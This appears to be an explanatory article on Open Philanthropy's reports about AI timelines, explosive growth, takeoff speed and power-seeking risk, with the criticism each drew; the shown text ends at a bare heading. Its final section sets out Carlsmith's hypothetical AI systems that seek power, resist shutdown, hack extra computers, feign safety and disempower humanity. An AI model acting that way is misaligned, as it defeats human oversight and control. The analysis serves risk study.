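# How Open Philanthropy's reports on AI timelines, power-seeking and takeoff became common planning assumptions

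## Open Philanthropy and why it wrote the reports

Open Philanthropy was an American grantmaking organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Between 2020 and 2023 its staff wrote a series of long reports about the future of artificial intelligence, initially to help the foundation decide where its money should go. Three of them became reference points for people who plan around AI: Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when AI would transform the world, Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that power-seeking AI systems cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects), and Tom Davidson's model of how quickly AI would go from automating some human work to automating all of it. Forecasters, research institutes and writers adopted the numbers and built on them.

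Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The partnership began in late 2011 as GiveWell Labs and became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Open Philanthropy*. It separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and dropped the word "Project" around the end of 2019. When it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, it reported that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, to causes including malaria vaccines, housing policy and farm animal welfare (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

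AI safety, meaning work to keep advanced AI from causing great harm, has been one of those causes since 2015, and the organisation gives far more money to it than any other funder. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put its AI safety grants at about $336 million in total and called it probably the world's largest funder of AI safety in 2023. As of November 2026, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists $409 million for 2025, against $60 million for the next largest funder.

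### Worldview investigations

Open Philanthropy has to choose among many causes before it can choose among grants, and the choice of causes can depend on beliefs that are hard to check. In 2016, for example, it gave at least a 10% chance that AI with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's would arrive within twenty years. In 2019 it set up a team to examine beliefs of this kind. *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder who then ran the organisation, called the work "worldview investigations". Analysts would pick out debatable views that played a key role in the choice of causes, examine the arguments for and against, and write them up so that outsiders could criticise them. Karnofsky added that it would be a major benefit if the work changed the organisation's own mind.

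Karnofsky thought it reasonably likely that more than half of all available capital would go to giving aimed at the long-run future of civilisation. He described the investigations as crucial for deciding how to divide money between long-run and nearer-term giving, and for setting priorities within the long-run share. They mattered much less for choosing among nearer-term causes such as global health.

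The work went slowly, and Karnofsky admitted that it had been harder than expected, because the questions drew on several academic fields and didn't fit the methods of any of them. An analyst had to learn several literatures without becoming expert in any, spend a long time getting comments from experts, and keep deciding which sub-questions deserved real effort. The team had started on a number of questions about AI risk but narrowed them to one, whether there is a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within the next couple of decades. By the time of that review, it had three drafts and had hired one person for the work, Davidson.

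An outsider's recollection fits this account. A commenter who had worked at CHAI, an academic AI safety centre that Open Philanthropy funded, recalled that an investigation generally took more than a year, with a slow last stage in which outside experts reviewed the text before publication. The comment appears under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of Open Philanthropy's views on AI.

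Open Philanthropy commissioned the reports in the sense that a ministry commissions a paper from its own economists, rather than from an independent body. It chose the subject, assigned it to analysts on its payroll and paid for their time. Karnofsky's original plan had left room for reports by contractors or grantees, but the organisation wrote the main ones in-house. Davidson credits Nick Beckstead, a colleague, with prompting the first of his reports and guiding it throughout. Outsiders contributed reviews and technical help, and some of them were also grantees, including Ought, which connected its forecasting tool to Cotra's model, and the research institute Epoch, which programmed Davidson's takeoff model. This doesn't make the estimates wrong, but the analysts were examining a belief their employer already held, so published criticism from people with no tie to the organisation is a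 better check than its own review process.

### Terms and units

"Transformative AI" is Open Philanthropy's term for the technology whose arrival it was trying to forecast. Berger and Oehlsen define it in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* as AI systems capable of driving changes at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution. The definition specifies the systems' effects but not their design. Davidson mostly wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined roughly as AI that can do practically any cognitive task as well as a human. A forecast for one is not quite a forecast for the other, although Davidson treated Cotra's method as usable for both.

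Cotra and Davidson measured how far off such systems were by the computation needed to train them. Training is the process in which a model learns from data, and its computation is counted in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The numbers are so large that they are given in powers of ten, and each factor of ten is called an "order of magnitude". Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) includes a family of hypotheses whose median training requirements range from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP, depending mostly on one uncertain property of the learning task. That range spans seven orders of magnitude, a factor of ten million.

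Algorithms also improve, so reaching a given level of ability takes less computation over time. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, accounts for this with "effective compute", which is physical computation multiplied by the quality of the software. If the software of 2025 is ten times as efficient as that of 2020, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. In Davidson's simplest calculation, the largest training run gains about half an order of magnitude of effective compute a year. At that pace, being wrong by two orders of magnitude about what AGI needs moves the date by four years, so even a wide range of estimates can give a usable forecast. Davidson states openly that this approach assumes researchers will reach AGI by improving and enlarging the current kind of system, and that it counts every new idea as a saving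 in computation.

A forecaster's "median date" for an event is the year by which they think there is a 50% chance it will have happened. Someone with a median of 2050 may think 2035 quite possible, and does not expect the event in 2050 in particular. Someone who thinks the event has less than a 50% chance of happening this century has no median before 2100.

The probabilities are degrees of belief. Nobody can rerun history to see how often AGI arrives by 2036, so a figure like 8% expresses how confident it is reasonable to be given certain information. Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) shows how to arrive at such a figure. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and who afterwards learned only how much effort went into it each year and that AGI had not arrived. He then asked what that person should have believed at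 the start of 2021.

Davidson started from Laplace's rule for estimating the chance of an event when nothing is known about its causes. After 64 years of research without AGI, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year, which accumulates to about 20% by 2036. He rejected this estimate because the same rule gives the first year of AI research an even chance of success. If the first year gets a chance of 1 in 300 instead, the chance after 64 failures is 1 in 364, and the total by 2036 is about 4%. Calendar years may be the wrong measure of effort, though, since the number of researchers and the computation they used were both growing fast. Measuring effort in researcher-years gives 8%, and measuring it in computation gives 15%. Davidson's central estimate of about 8% came from a weighted mixture of these approaches, with some weight on AGI being impossible.

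Davidson set the weights by intuition and said so, and other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%. A reader who prefers 1 in 100 to 1 in 300 for that first year gets 9% in the calendar-year version, where Davidson got 4%, and neither has made a mistake. The more famous numbers in the later reports are also calculated exactly from judgements that another careful person could make differently.

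### The reports and their answers

Two reports from 2020 provided groundwork, and Karnofsky lists both in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*. One is Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain, and the other is David Roodman's model of past and future economic growth. Cotra drew on Carlsmith's brain report for the timelines report, and Davidson's takeoff model used Cotra's distribution for the computation that AGI requires. Rough agreement between the takeoff model and the timelines report on that amount is therefore not independent confirmation.

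Roodman's work led to Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Davidson asked whether it could grow by 30% a year, doubling every two or three years. For a grantmaker deciding how much AI matters, this was a way of asking whether "as large as the Industrial Revolution" was a realistic description of its effects.

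Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which had been public as a draft since April 2021, turned from dates to danger. The main reports, in the order in which they became public, are these:

| Public from | Author | Question | Headline answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Cotra | When will it be affordable to train transformative AI? | Median around 2050 |
| March 2021 | Davidson | What chance of AGI by 2036 is reasonable before looking at how close the technology seems? | About 8%, and 20% by 2100 |
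| April 2021 | Carlsmith | How likely is an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070? | About 5%, raised to over 10% in May 2022 |
| June 2021 | Davidson | Could AI push world economic growth to 30% a year by 2100? | Plausibly, yes |
| 2023 | Davidson | Once AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, how long until it could automate all of them? | Median of about 3 years |

The team had no single answer on timelines. Davidson's 2021 figures put the median beyond 2100, but they deliberately left out everything known about how capable AI systems had become, and Davidson offered them as a starting point for others to update. The takeoff model gives a median of 2043 for AGI, while Cotra's framework gives 2053 with the same training requirements. The takeoff model's date is ten years earlier because it assumes more spending, includes AI speeding up AI research, and allows for reaching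 full automation sooner by running AI on enormous amounts of computation. Someone looking for Open Philanthropy's timeline in 2023 could have found all three, and most people cited Cotra's.

### Drafts, personal views and institutional views

Cotra's report comes with the most caveats. In its opening note, she calls it a work in progress that "does not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view". She had put it online to gather comments and let others build on it, without an official publication or even a blog post, and she asked readers not to spread it "in a low-bandwidth way", for instance by posting the key graphs on Facebook or Twitter. The report grew out of discussions with two technical advisors, Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. She wrote that the project had since broadened, that the conclusions were her own,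 and that readers should not take the report as representing either man's views.

In her announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), Cotra went further, writing that the particular estimates were "very much in flux" and that she had not fully worked in the comments received since July. She added that the conclusions did not "yet" reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view. A few months later, Karnofsky's annual review counted the draft among the reports that Open Philanthropy had "completed and published", so readers who learned of it from the review would have thought it more settled than those who opened the document.

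Carlsmith likewise presented the power-seeking report as his own rough and unstable view, not the institution's, and Karnofsky and Berger still called it a draft in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*. Davidson's 2021 reports were regular publications on the organisation's website, and the one on timelines linked to reviews by three academics. In the takeoff report, he kept the model's output separate from a second table of his personal beliefs, and described those beliefs as "still massively in flux".

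Not everyone took the disclaimers at face value. Yudkowsky recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports were representative of the organisation's view. The former CHAI researcher who answered him agreed that, if one had to ascribe beliefs to the organisation around 2020, a median timeline of about thirty years and a 10% chance of ruin would be about right, but objected that this left out a lot of detail. Both accounts are recollections from years later, but they suggest that people close to the organisation saw the reports as nearer to a house view than the disclaimers implied.

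The authors published judgements that they expected to change, and at least one soon did. Carlsmith revised his 5% estimate after thirteen months. Did the people who adopted these figures check the reasoning first, or did they rely on the standing of the authors and their employer? Did they update their own assumptions when the figures changed?

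## The biological anchors report and its median near 2050

Cotra forecasts the year when the computation a developer can afford will match the computation needed to train a transformative model. The amount needed falls as researchers find better algorithms, and the amount a developer can afford rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Cotra made this calculation for one very large model, trained once and then copied many times, because developers were already building the strongest AI systems of 2020 that way. Many smaller systems working together could also transform the economy, so she used the date for a single large model as a proxy for when AI of any kind would do so. In its 2022 guide to the report, Epoch AI suggested reading her date as a soft upper bound, since one giant training run is an unusually brute-force way to produce transformative AI.

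### From a brain to a training run

Cotra estimated the computation needed with 2020 algorithms in six ways, and tied each to a biological quantity, which she called an anchor. Four of the six start from the speed at which the model would have to run, which she estimated from the brain's. She took the human brain to perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much for every second of experience. The neural networks of 2020 performed a fairly steady number of operations per parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). That ratio gave her a model with about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She then multiplied three things:

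training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per training example × number of examples

The number of examples grows roughly as the 0.8th power of the number of parameters. The middle term, which Cotra calls the "effective horizon length", is harder to estimate. It measures how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A second or so is enough for predicting the next word, but running a company might require years.

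Cotra thought models with short horizons could automate a good deal of work, such as customer service calls and routine coding. But a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does, and natural selection shaped that ability over generations lasting months or years. Human feedback, or breaking long tasks into short steps, might shorten the horizon. She couldn't settle the question, so she made three anchors, with median horizons of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year.

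In one of her smaller examples, Cotra applied the formula to a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed an hour of play per example and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters running at 10^11 FLOP per second of experience. Training it would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices of around 10^17 FLOP per dollar. She thought the cost was enough to explain why nobody had done it.

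The genome anchor uses the same formula but replaces the parameter count with the number of bytes in the human genome, 750 million, on the idea that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than whole brains. Cotra was sceptical because, if a genome's worth of parameters were enough, the video-game model would have cost only a few million dollars, and researchers had tried that kind of learning without success.

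The other two anchors don't use the formula. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's speed by the roughly one billion seconds a person takes to reach peak productivity, which gives 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had been trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text and was still much less useful than a person at nearly every language-based job. The evolution anchor adds up the computation of every animal brain since the first neurons.

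Cotra also trimmed the low end of each distribution. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and if that had been enough for a transformative model, some company would probably have built one. She gave no probability to anything below that level and reduced the probability of everything from there up to 10^27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and very little from most of the others.

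| Anchor | Median with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Requirement halves every | Most that algorithms can save | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 3 years | 100-fold | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 15% |
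| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 10% |
| None: all of these are too low | | | | 10% |

Cotra set the weights by judgement. She thought there was about an 80% chance that the computation used in a long-horizon training run, or less, would be enough, and about a 90% chance that the total computation done over evolution, or less, would be. She put 10% on the last row of the table and could imagine someone defending 25%, but not 50%. Epoch AI miscopied the table in its guide, giving the short-horizon anchor 15% and the long-horizon one 20%.

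### Where the curves cross

For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that matching the performance of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, a halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress because many researchers had worked directly on that benchmark, which nobody could yet do for a transformative task.

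Cotra's report combines forecasts of the price of computation and of spending on the largest training run to estimate how much computation will be affordable. According to Epoch AI's guide, the report assumes that the price halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. It assumes that spending starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Cotra based that ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

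The medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, can be worked through by hand. In 2025, $1 billion buys about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the training requirement has fallen from 3 × 10^34 to about 5 × 10^33. The affordable run is therefore too small by a factor of 13 million, or nearly 24 doublings. Each year, higher spending closes the gap by half a doubling, cheaper computation by 0.4 and better algorithms by another half. At 1.4 doublings a year, the gap would close in 2042.

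The algorithmic savings run out in 2040, with the requirement at 3 × 10^31, and spending reaches its limit of 1% of American GDP, nearly $400 billion, around 2042. After that, only cheaper chips and economic growth make the training run more affordable, and it comes within budget in about 2044. If the medium-horizon anchor is right, there is an even chance of having enough computation by then. The same calculation puts the lifetime anchor before 2030, the short-horizon anchor in the mid-2030s, the genome anchor in the early 2040s, the long-horizon anchor in the early 2060s and the evolution anchor in the late 2070s. This calculation assumes steady exponential growth up to each limit, and a more gradual slowdown would push the later dates back.

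Cotra's weighted average of the full distributions put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 10% by 2031, 47% by 2050, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. The 2100 figure is no higher partly because she assumed that transformative AI won't arrive this century if every anchor is too low. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalled her bottom line in 2020 as about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050, and said this was roughly her all-things-considered view. She had argued that the model probably gives too much probability to early dates, because regulation and other unforeseen obstacles could cause delays, and too little to late dates, because researchers will probably have found other routes by then.

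Horizon length was Cotra's largest stated uncertainty, and one of her calculations shows how much it affects the computation needed for training. The calculation assumes that a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of the remainder to the next, and so on up to about 32 years. If the share is 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the average is 4.4 years, and training needs about 150,000 times as much computation. Cotra began the project leaning towards long horizons and ended it very uncertain. She spent the least time on algorithmic progress, which she said she had researched very little, and her estimate of it later proved to be the most serious mistake.

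Scott Alexander changed several of the report's assumptions at once in *Biological Anchors* (2022), his long assessment of it on Astral Codex Ten, and the median stayed nearly where it was.

Alexander lowered the medium-horizon anchor's weight to 20%, gave the genome anchor none, and spread the rest evenly over the other four. He cut the spending ceiling to 0.1% of GDP and assumed slower economic growth, a slower fall in chip prices and faster algorithmic progress. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. Some changes pushed the date later and one pushed it earlier, so the small shift is weak evidence of how the model responds to several errors in the same direction.

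### Averaging answers that contradict one another

David Roodman, whose growth model was part of the same series of investigations, reviewed a draft in April 2020. His main complaint was that the anchors all estimate the same number but contradict one another. Someone with two uncertain measurements of one length would multiply the two probability distributions, which concentrates belief where they overlap. Cotra instead averaged the anchors' distributions, which preserves the disagreement.

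The choice matters a good deal. Averaging a distribution centred on 10^28 FLOP with one centred on 10^41 leaves two humps. Multiplying them, if they are equally wide, leaves one peak at about 3 × 10^34, far from either centre. (By coincidence, that is the medium-horizon median.)

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the anchors are rival hypotheses, not repeated measurements. The first transformative model will need either a short horizon or a long one, and the weights express how likely each case is. They were right about the arithmetic, but they didn't address Roodman's main proposal. He had raised the arithmetic mostly to argue for a single framework with two levels of training. At the inner level, one network would learn, as an animal does while it matures. At the outer level, researchers would search through designs, as evolution did. A lifetime and the whole of evolution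 are then parts of one process, and the question is how much of the outer search engineers can skip.

### Whether brains bear on machines

Yudkowsky published the best-known attack on the report in December 2021, as a fictional dialogue called *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. It began with the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, who in 1988 forecast human-level AI for 2010 by estimating when computers would match the brain's processing power. His hardware forecast was nearly right, but human-level AI didn't arrive. Cotra's estimate, unlike Moravec's, included the computation needed for training, but Yudkowsky thought the method had a more basic flaw. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, yet nobody concludes that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He argued that brains and machines use energy in entirely different ways and presumably use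 computation differently too, so combining ignorance about both can't produce a date.

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI performance had improved steadily with power use, if machines had begun to show insect-like abilities at around insect-level power, and if no better measure were available. Those conditions did roughly hold for computation. This is a good defence of computation as a measure of progress, because it rests on how AI systems had behaved. It gives less support to using the brain to estimate how much computation is needed, because a quantity can track progress well even when no one knows how much of it is enough.

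Yudkowsky's second argument concerned algorithms. Cotra treated every new idea as a reduction in the computation required, which halves every two or three years. Yudkowsky said that applying this rate to the past implies that a program using 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation could have played Go at a professional level, which he found absurd. He expected the builders of AGI to use an entirely different method, one that Cotra's curve could not represent.

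In the most popular reply on LessWrong, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that computation had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few, and that much of the progress in software had come from having better hardware for experiments. Mark Xu added that each algorithm has a range in which more computation helps, and that new algorithms mainly extend that range.

Paul Christiano used data from chess to compare gains from software and hardware. Modern software could win the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation than the actual winner used, while modern hardware would cut the cost by a factor of far more than a thousand. But software matters much more if the target is the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs can't reach it at any practical scale. The 2015 comparison is closer to Cotra's question, which was how far the algorithms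 of 2020 would have to scale to do something no program had done. The chess data therefore support Yudkowsky's position on this point more than hers.

Yudkowsky also argued that new methods would probably bring AI sooner than Cotra's model implied, and said his own median fell well before 2050. Karnofsky replied that deep learning had dominated the field for nearly a decade and that it was odd to be confident of a new paradigm by 2040. Each turned out to be partly right. Alexander concluded in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky seemed to predict had occurred, but that timelines had shortened anyway.

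Yudkowsky also cited "Platt's Law", the joke that every forecast puts AI thirty years away. Cotra's model, written in 2020, gave 2052. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, tested the idea on past predictions collected by the research group AI Impacts. The fitted line did not match the law. The match improved considerably after he removed every prediction later than 2100, a step he called arbitrary, and the typical forecast was then 25 years out. This evidence is too weak to show that Cotra's estimate was just another instance of the pattern.

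Karnofsky's broader defence, in his essay *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, was that critics had mistaken the report's purpose. He agreed there with most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out to him, but still called the method the biggest input into his own timelines apart from trust in other people's views. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for general readers on his blog Cold Takes, he called it the forecast he found most informative, but counted its complexity and many assumptions against it.

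Alexander's 2022 review was less favorable. He parodied the method with a Victorian who notices that the Moon travels through space, extrapolates the length of ocean liners until they match its diameter, and predicts spaceships for 2052. Even so, the replies about computation and paradigms persuaded him that the report deserved some weight, and he wrote that his update was not "literally zero". He declined to work out how large it should be and kept his existing estimate, because Cotra's date was about the average of the forecasts he already relied on, from the forecasting site Metaculus and a survey of AI experts.

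### How much of the answer is Moore's Law

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made a different criticism, that the elaborate model added little to the assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, would continue. If it does, there will eventually be enough computation for almost anything, including a rerun of evolution.

Cotra's own growth rates largely support this. They make roughly 10^36 FLOP affordable by 2100, which matches the evolution anchor's median after algorithmic progress. If chip prices instead stayed at their 2025 level, the most heavily weighted anchor, the medium-horizon one, would not become affordable this century at its median. The largest affordable run in 2100 would be a little under 10^30 FLOP, about a thirtieth of that anchor's median requirement even after all its algorithmic savings.

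Alexander didn't quite see why the objection mattered, since every forecast assumes background conditions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth. A model can be useful by calculating what follows from those conditions. That is reasonable up to a point, and in the medium-horizon calculation, cheaper chips account for less than a third of the progress between 2025 and 2044, while bigger budgets and better algorithms account for the rest. Alexander did credit nostalgebraist with the more general point that a model with many parts can depend mainly on one or two of them.

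### The gap between natural and artificial designs

All of the anchors need a rule for converting biological quantities into engineering estimates. Cotra's came largely from Christiano, who had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts. The inventions were about one to three orders of magnitude worse in the resources needed to run them, such as energy, and about three to five orders worse in the resources needed to make them. If the gap is similar across many domains, it is reasonable to assume that it will be similar for AI.

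The support for this was an eight-page document. In the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the former CHAI researcher calls that support "very small and fragile", though he defends the report as the least bad method available. He doesn't think he could repeat the exercise faithfully, because he can't tell how Christiano chose which measures to compare. He would want a fixed procedure, more artefacts, some theory of why the gap should be constant, and a check that the gap was the same in 1950 or 2000.

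The last check already looks bad. Alexander noted that the estimates in Christiano's table span five orders of magnitude, and that human solar power was several orders of magnitude worse than nature's a few decades ago and might overtake it a few decades from now. A constant is a poor way to represent a gap that closes over time. He still found the table useful for showing that the differences are finite and usually amount to a few orders of magnitude. The table can therefore justify wider error bars, but it can't supply a central value.

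The central value matters because Cotra estimated that each factor of ten in the model's running speed changes the training computation by about a factor of a hundred. She used a gap of one order of magnitude, the favourable end of Christiano's range for running costs. Removing the gap moves the medium-horizon crossing from about 2044 to about 2037, while widening it to three orders, the other end of the range, moves the crossing to the 2070s. As a second line of evidence, she compared AI systems with animals of similar computing power, and AlphaStar ranked level with a honeybee. Alexander questioned in what sense the two were equally impressive.

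### The nematodes

The evolution anchor attracted the most ridicule. Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds, by the computation that all animals perform in a second. There are perhaps 10^21 nematodes, a group of tiny worms, and she assumed each one performs 10,000 FLOP per second, for a total of 10^25. The 7 billion humans alive today perform nearly as much computation, but humans did not exist for almost all of that history, so she assumed the average ancestor computed as much as a nematode. The total over 10^16 seconds is 10^41 FLOP.

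She meant this mostly as an upper bound. By the same count, AlphaStar's training run equals less than one second of evolution, and machines had already matched animals at some tasks, such as recognising objects, with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used. She also saw easy ways to improve on evolution by using smaller populations and clearer signals of fitness. She did not lower the figure to account for this, partly because she might have missed other computation that should be included, and she called this "an easy fudge".

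The compute needed to simulate environments is one example. Animals evolved in the real world, but artificial evolution needs a simulated one. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the anchor therefore can't serve as an upper bound. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects the proposed corrections, which vary widely. Nuño Sempere's estimate of the extra compute is too small to change the total, Ege Erdil's estimate for simulating the whole Earth brings it to 10^45 FLOP, and simulating down to the molecules brings it to 10^60. These corrections don't move the median much, since the anchor has a weight of 10% and becomes affordable only late in the century anyway. They do weaken Karnofsky's defence of the report as a way to bound the date, because that use depends on a reliable upper bound.

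The dispute resumed in 2026, when Alexander argued that the strange anchors had done no harm, because the highest and lowest cancel out and using only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast. A reply on LessWrong compared this to an economist whose growth forecast includes a chance of the Second Coming at one end and a chance of alien technology at the other. Even if the two cancelled out, a minister who saw them would stop trusting the numbers in between.

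Alexander's claim is right about the median. Cotra put 35% on the three anchors below the medium-horizon one, and 35% on the two above it together with the possibility that all six are too low, so the median of the combined distribution was bound to fall within the medium-horizon anchor's range. That is only as reassuring as the judgement behind the weights, which was the same judgement behind Cotra's decision to include the nematodes.

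Nearly all of the report's 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 comes from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, and Cotra thought the lifetime anchor unlikely. Readers who used only the median could ignore these extreme anchors, but anyone who planned around the chance of transformative AI within fifteen years was relying on them.

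## The power-seeking report and its 5% estimate of catastrophe

Carlsmith's report covers one kind of disaster, in which AI systems with the wrong objectives take power from humans and keep it. He broke the path to that disaster into six claims, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to get his 5%. He chose 2070 as the end date because he and many of his readers, or their children, should live to see whether the claims come true.

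The 5% estimate covers only part of the danger from AI. It excludes people who use AI to seize power for themselves, AI systems that cause a disaster without seeking power, and any catastrophe after 2070.

### Systems that plan

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he called APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. That model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Roughly, the system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or resisted being switched off, and it would use those predictions in its plans.

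AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans, but it models only the game. A thermostat doesn't plan at all. A language model that writes a good business plan on request wouldn't qualify either, unless it chose what to write in order to advance some objective. But several simple systems can together form an APS system. Carlsmith imagined automating a chief executive with one system that generates plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, a third that predicts whether a panel of people would judge them legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together they would pursue long-term earnings, though none of them does so alone.

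Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold for capability. An APS system does not have to match humans at everything, and he warned that some systems above the threshold might not be very threatening even in large numbers.

### Why a planner might seek power

Carlsmith built his case on the idea that power helps with almost any objective. He argued that if a strategically aware planner sometimes pursues the wrong objective, people should expect by default that it will sometimes seek power in ways its designers didn't intend, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and time before someone switches it off all give a planner more options, which makes it likelier that one of them leads to what it wants. A system could therefore seek power without being hostile to anyone.

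Suppose designers want an AI system to supply electricity to two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one during storms. The harm from this failure is limited. The danger Carlsmith had in mind begins if the system also hacks into extra computers to improve its routing, or resists when engineers try to remove it from the grid.

Carlsmith's main empirical example was an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide and seek among movable blocks and ramps. The agents earned reward only for hiding or finding, but the hiders learned to lock blocks to seal their room, the seekers learned to use ramps to get in, and the hiders then learned to take the ramps first. Carlsmith acknowledged that the environment was very simple, that it was unclear how much the agents planned, and that the researchers weren't trying to discourage this behavior. The experiment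 is good evidence that agents learn to control resources when doing so helps them earn reward, but it doesn't show whether training could stop them.

One objection is that most people don't devote their lives to gaining power. Carlsmith replied that this mostly reflects their circumstances, since laws, scruples and competitors of similar ability mean that trying is rarely worthwhile. Most people never try to found a billion-dollar company, though they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

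A harder objection is that training might teach systems never to consider plans that involve taking power, much as most people rarely consider murder. Carlsmith agreed that this would be great news but doubted it would be easy, because a system would have to keep overlooking options that would help it according to its own model of the world. He also said, however, that this was one of the parts of his argument where abstractions were most likely to mislead.

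### The six premises

The names in the table below are the ones that reviewers later used. Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
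| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: some of this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith spent little time on timelines. He pointed to Metaculus forecasts, a survey of experts, and Cotra's model, which gave transformative AI more than a 65% chance by 2070. His estimate of the risk of catastrophe therefore depends partly on her forecast.

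Carlsmith gave an 80% probability to the premise that there will be strong incentives to build AI systems that are powerful, agentic and strategically aware. The remaining 20% is mostly the chance that planning and strategic awareness turn out not to be very useful, because collections of specialised systems can do the work. He used "incentives" broadly. For example, if people want tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, there are incentives to build flammable tables. A later critic misread the premise as only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI, overlooking that the systems must also be powerful and strategically aware.

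Carlsmith found the difficulty of alignment the hardest premise to judge. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power improperly, whatever input it received. But developers need only worry about the inputs a system actually receives, and they can limit its abilities, monitor it and test it before release. However, a system might pretend to be safer than it is, or competition might push developers to release systems they have doubts about.

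The threshold for a high-impact failure, a trillion dollars of damage, is lower than it sounds. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, and Carlsmith cited an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. The world could therefore suffer a high-impact failure without being close to losing control. Carlsmith still put the chance of disempowerment after such a failure at 40%, because he thought a society that had let things go that far would be in a poor position to recover. He said he hadn't thought very much about whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

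### How far the answer moves

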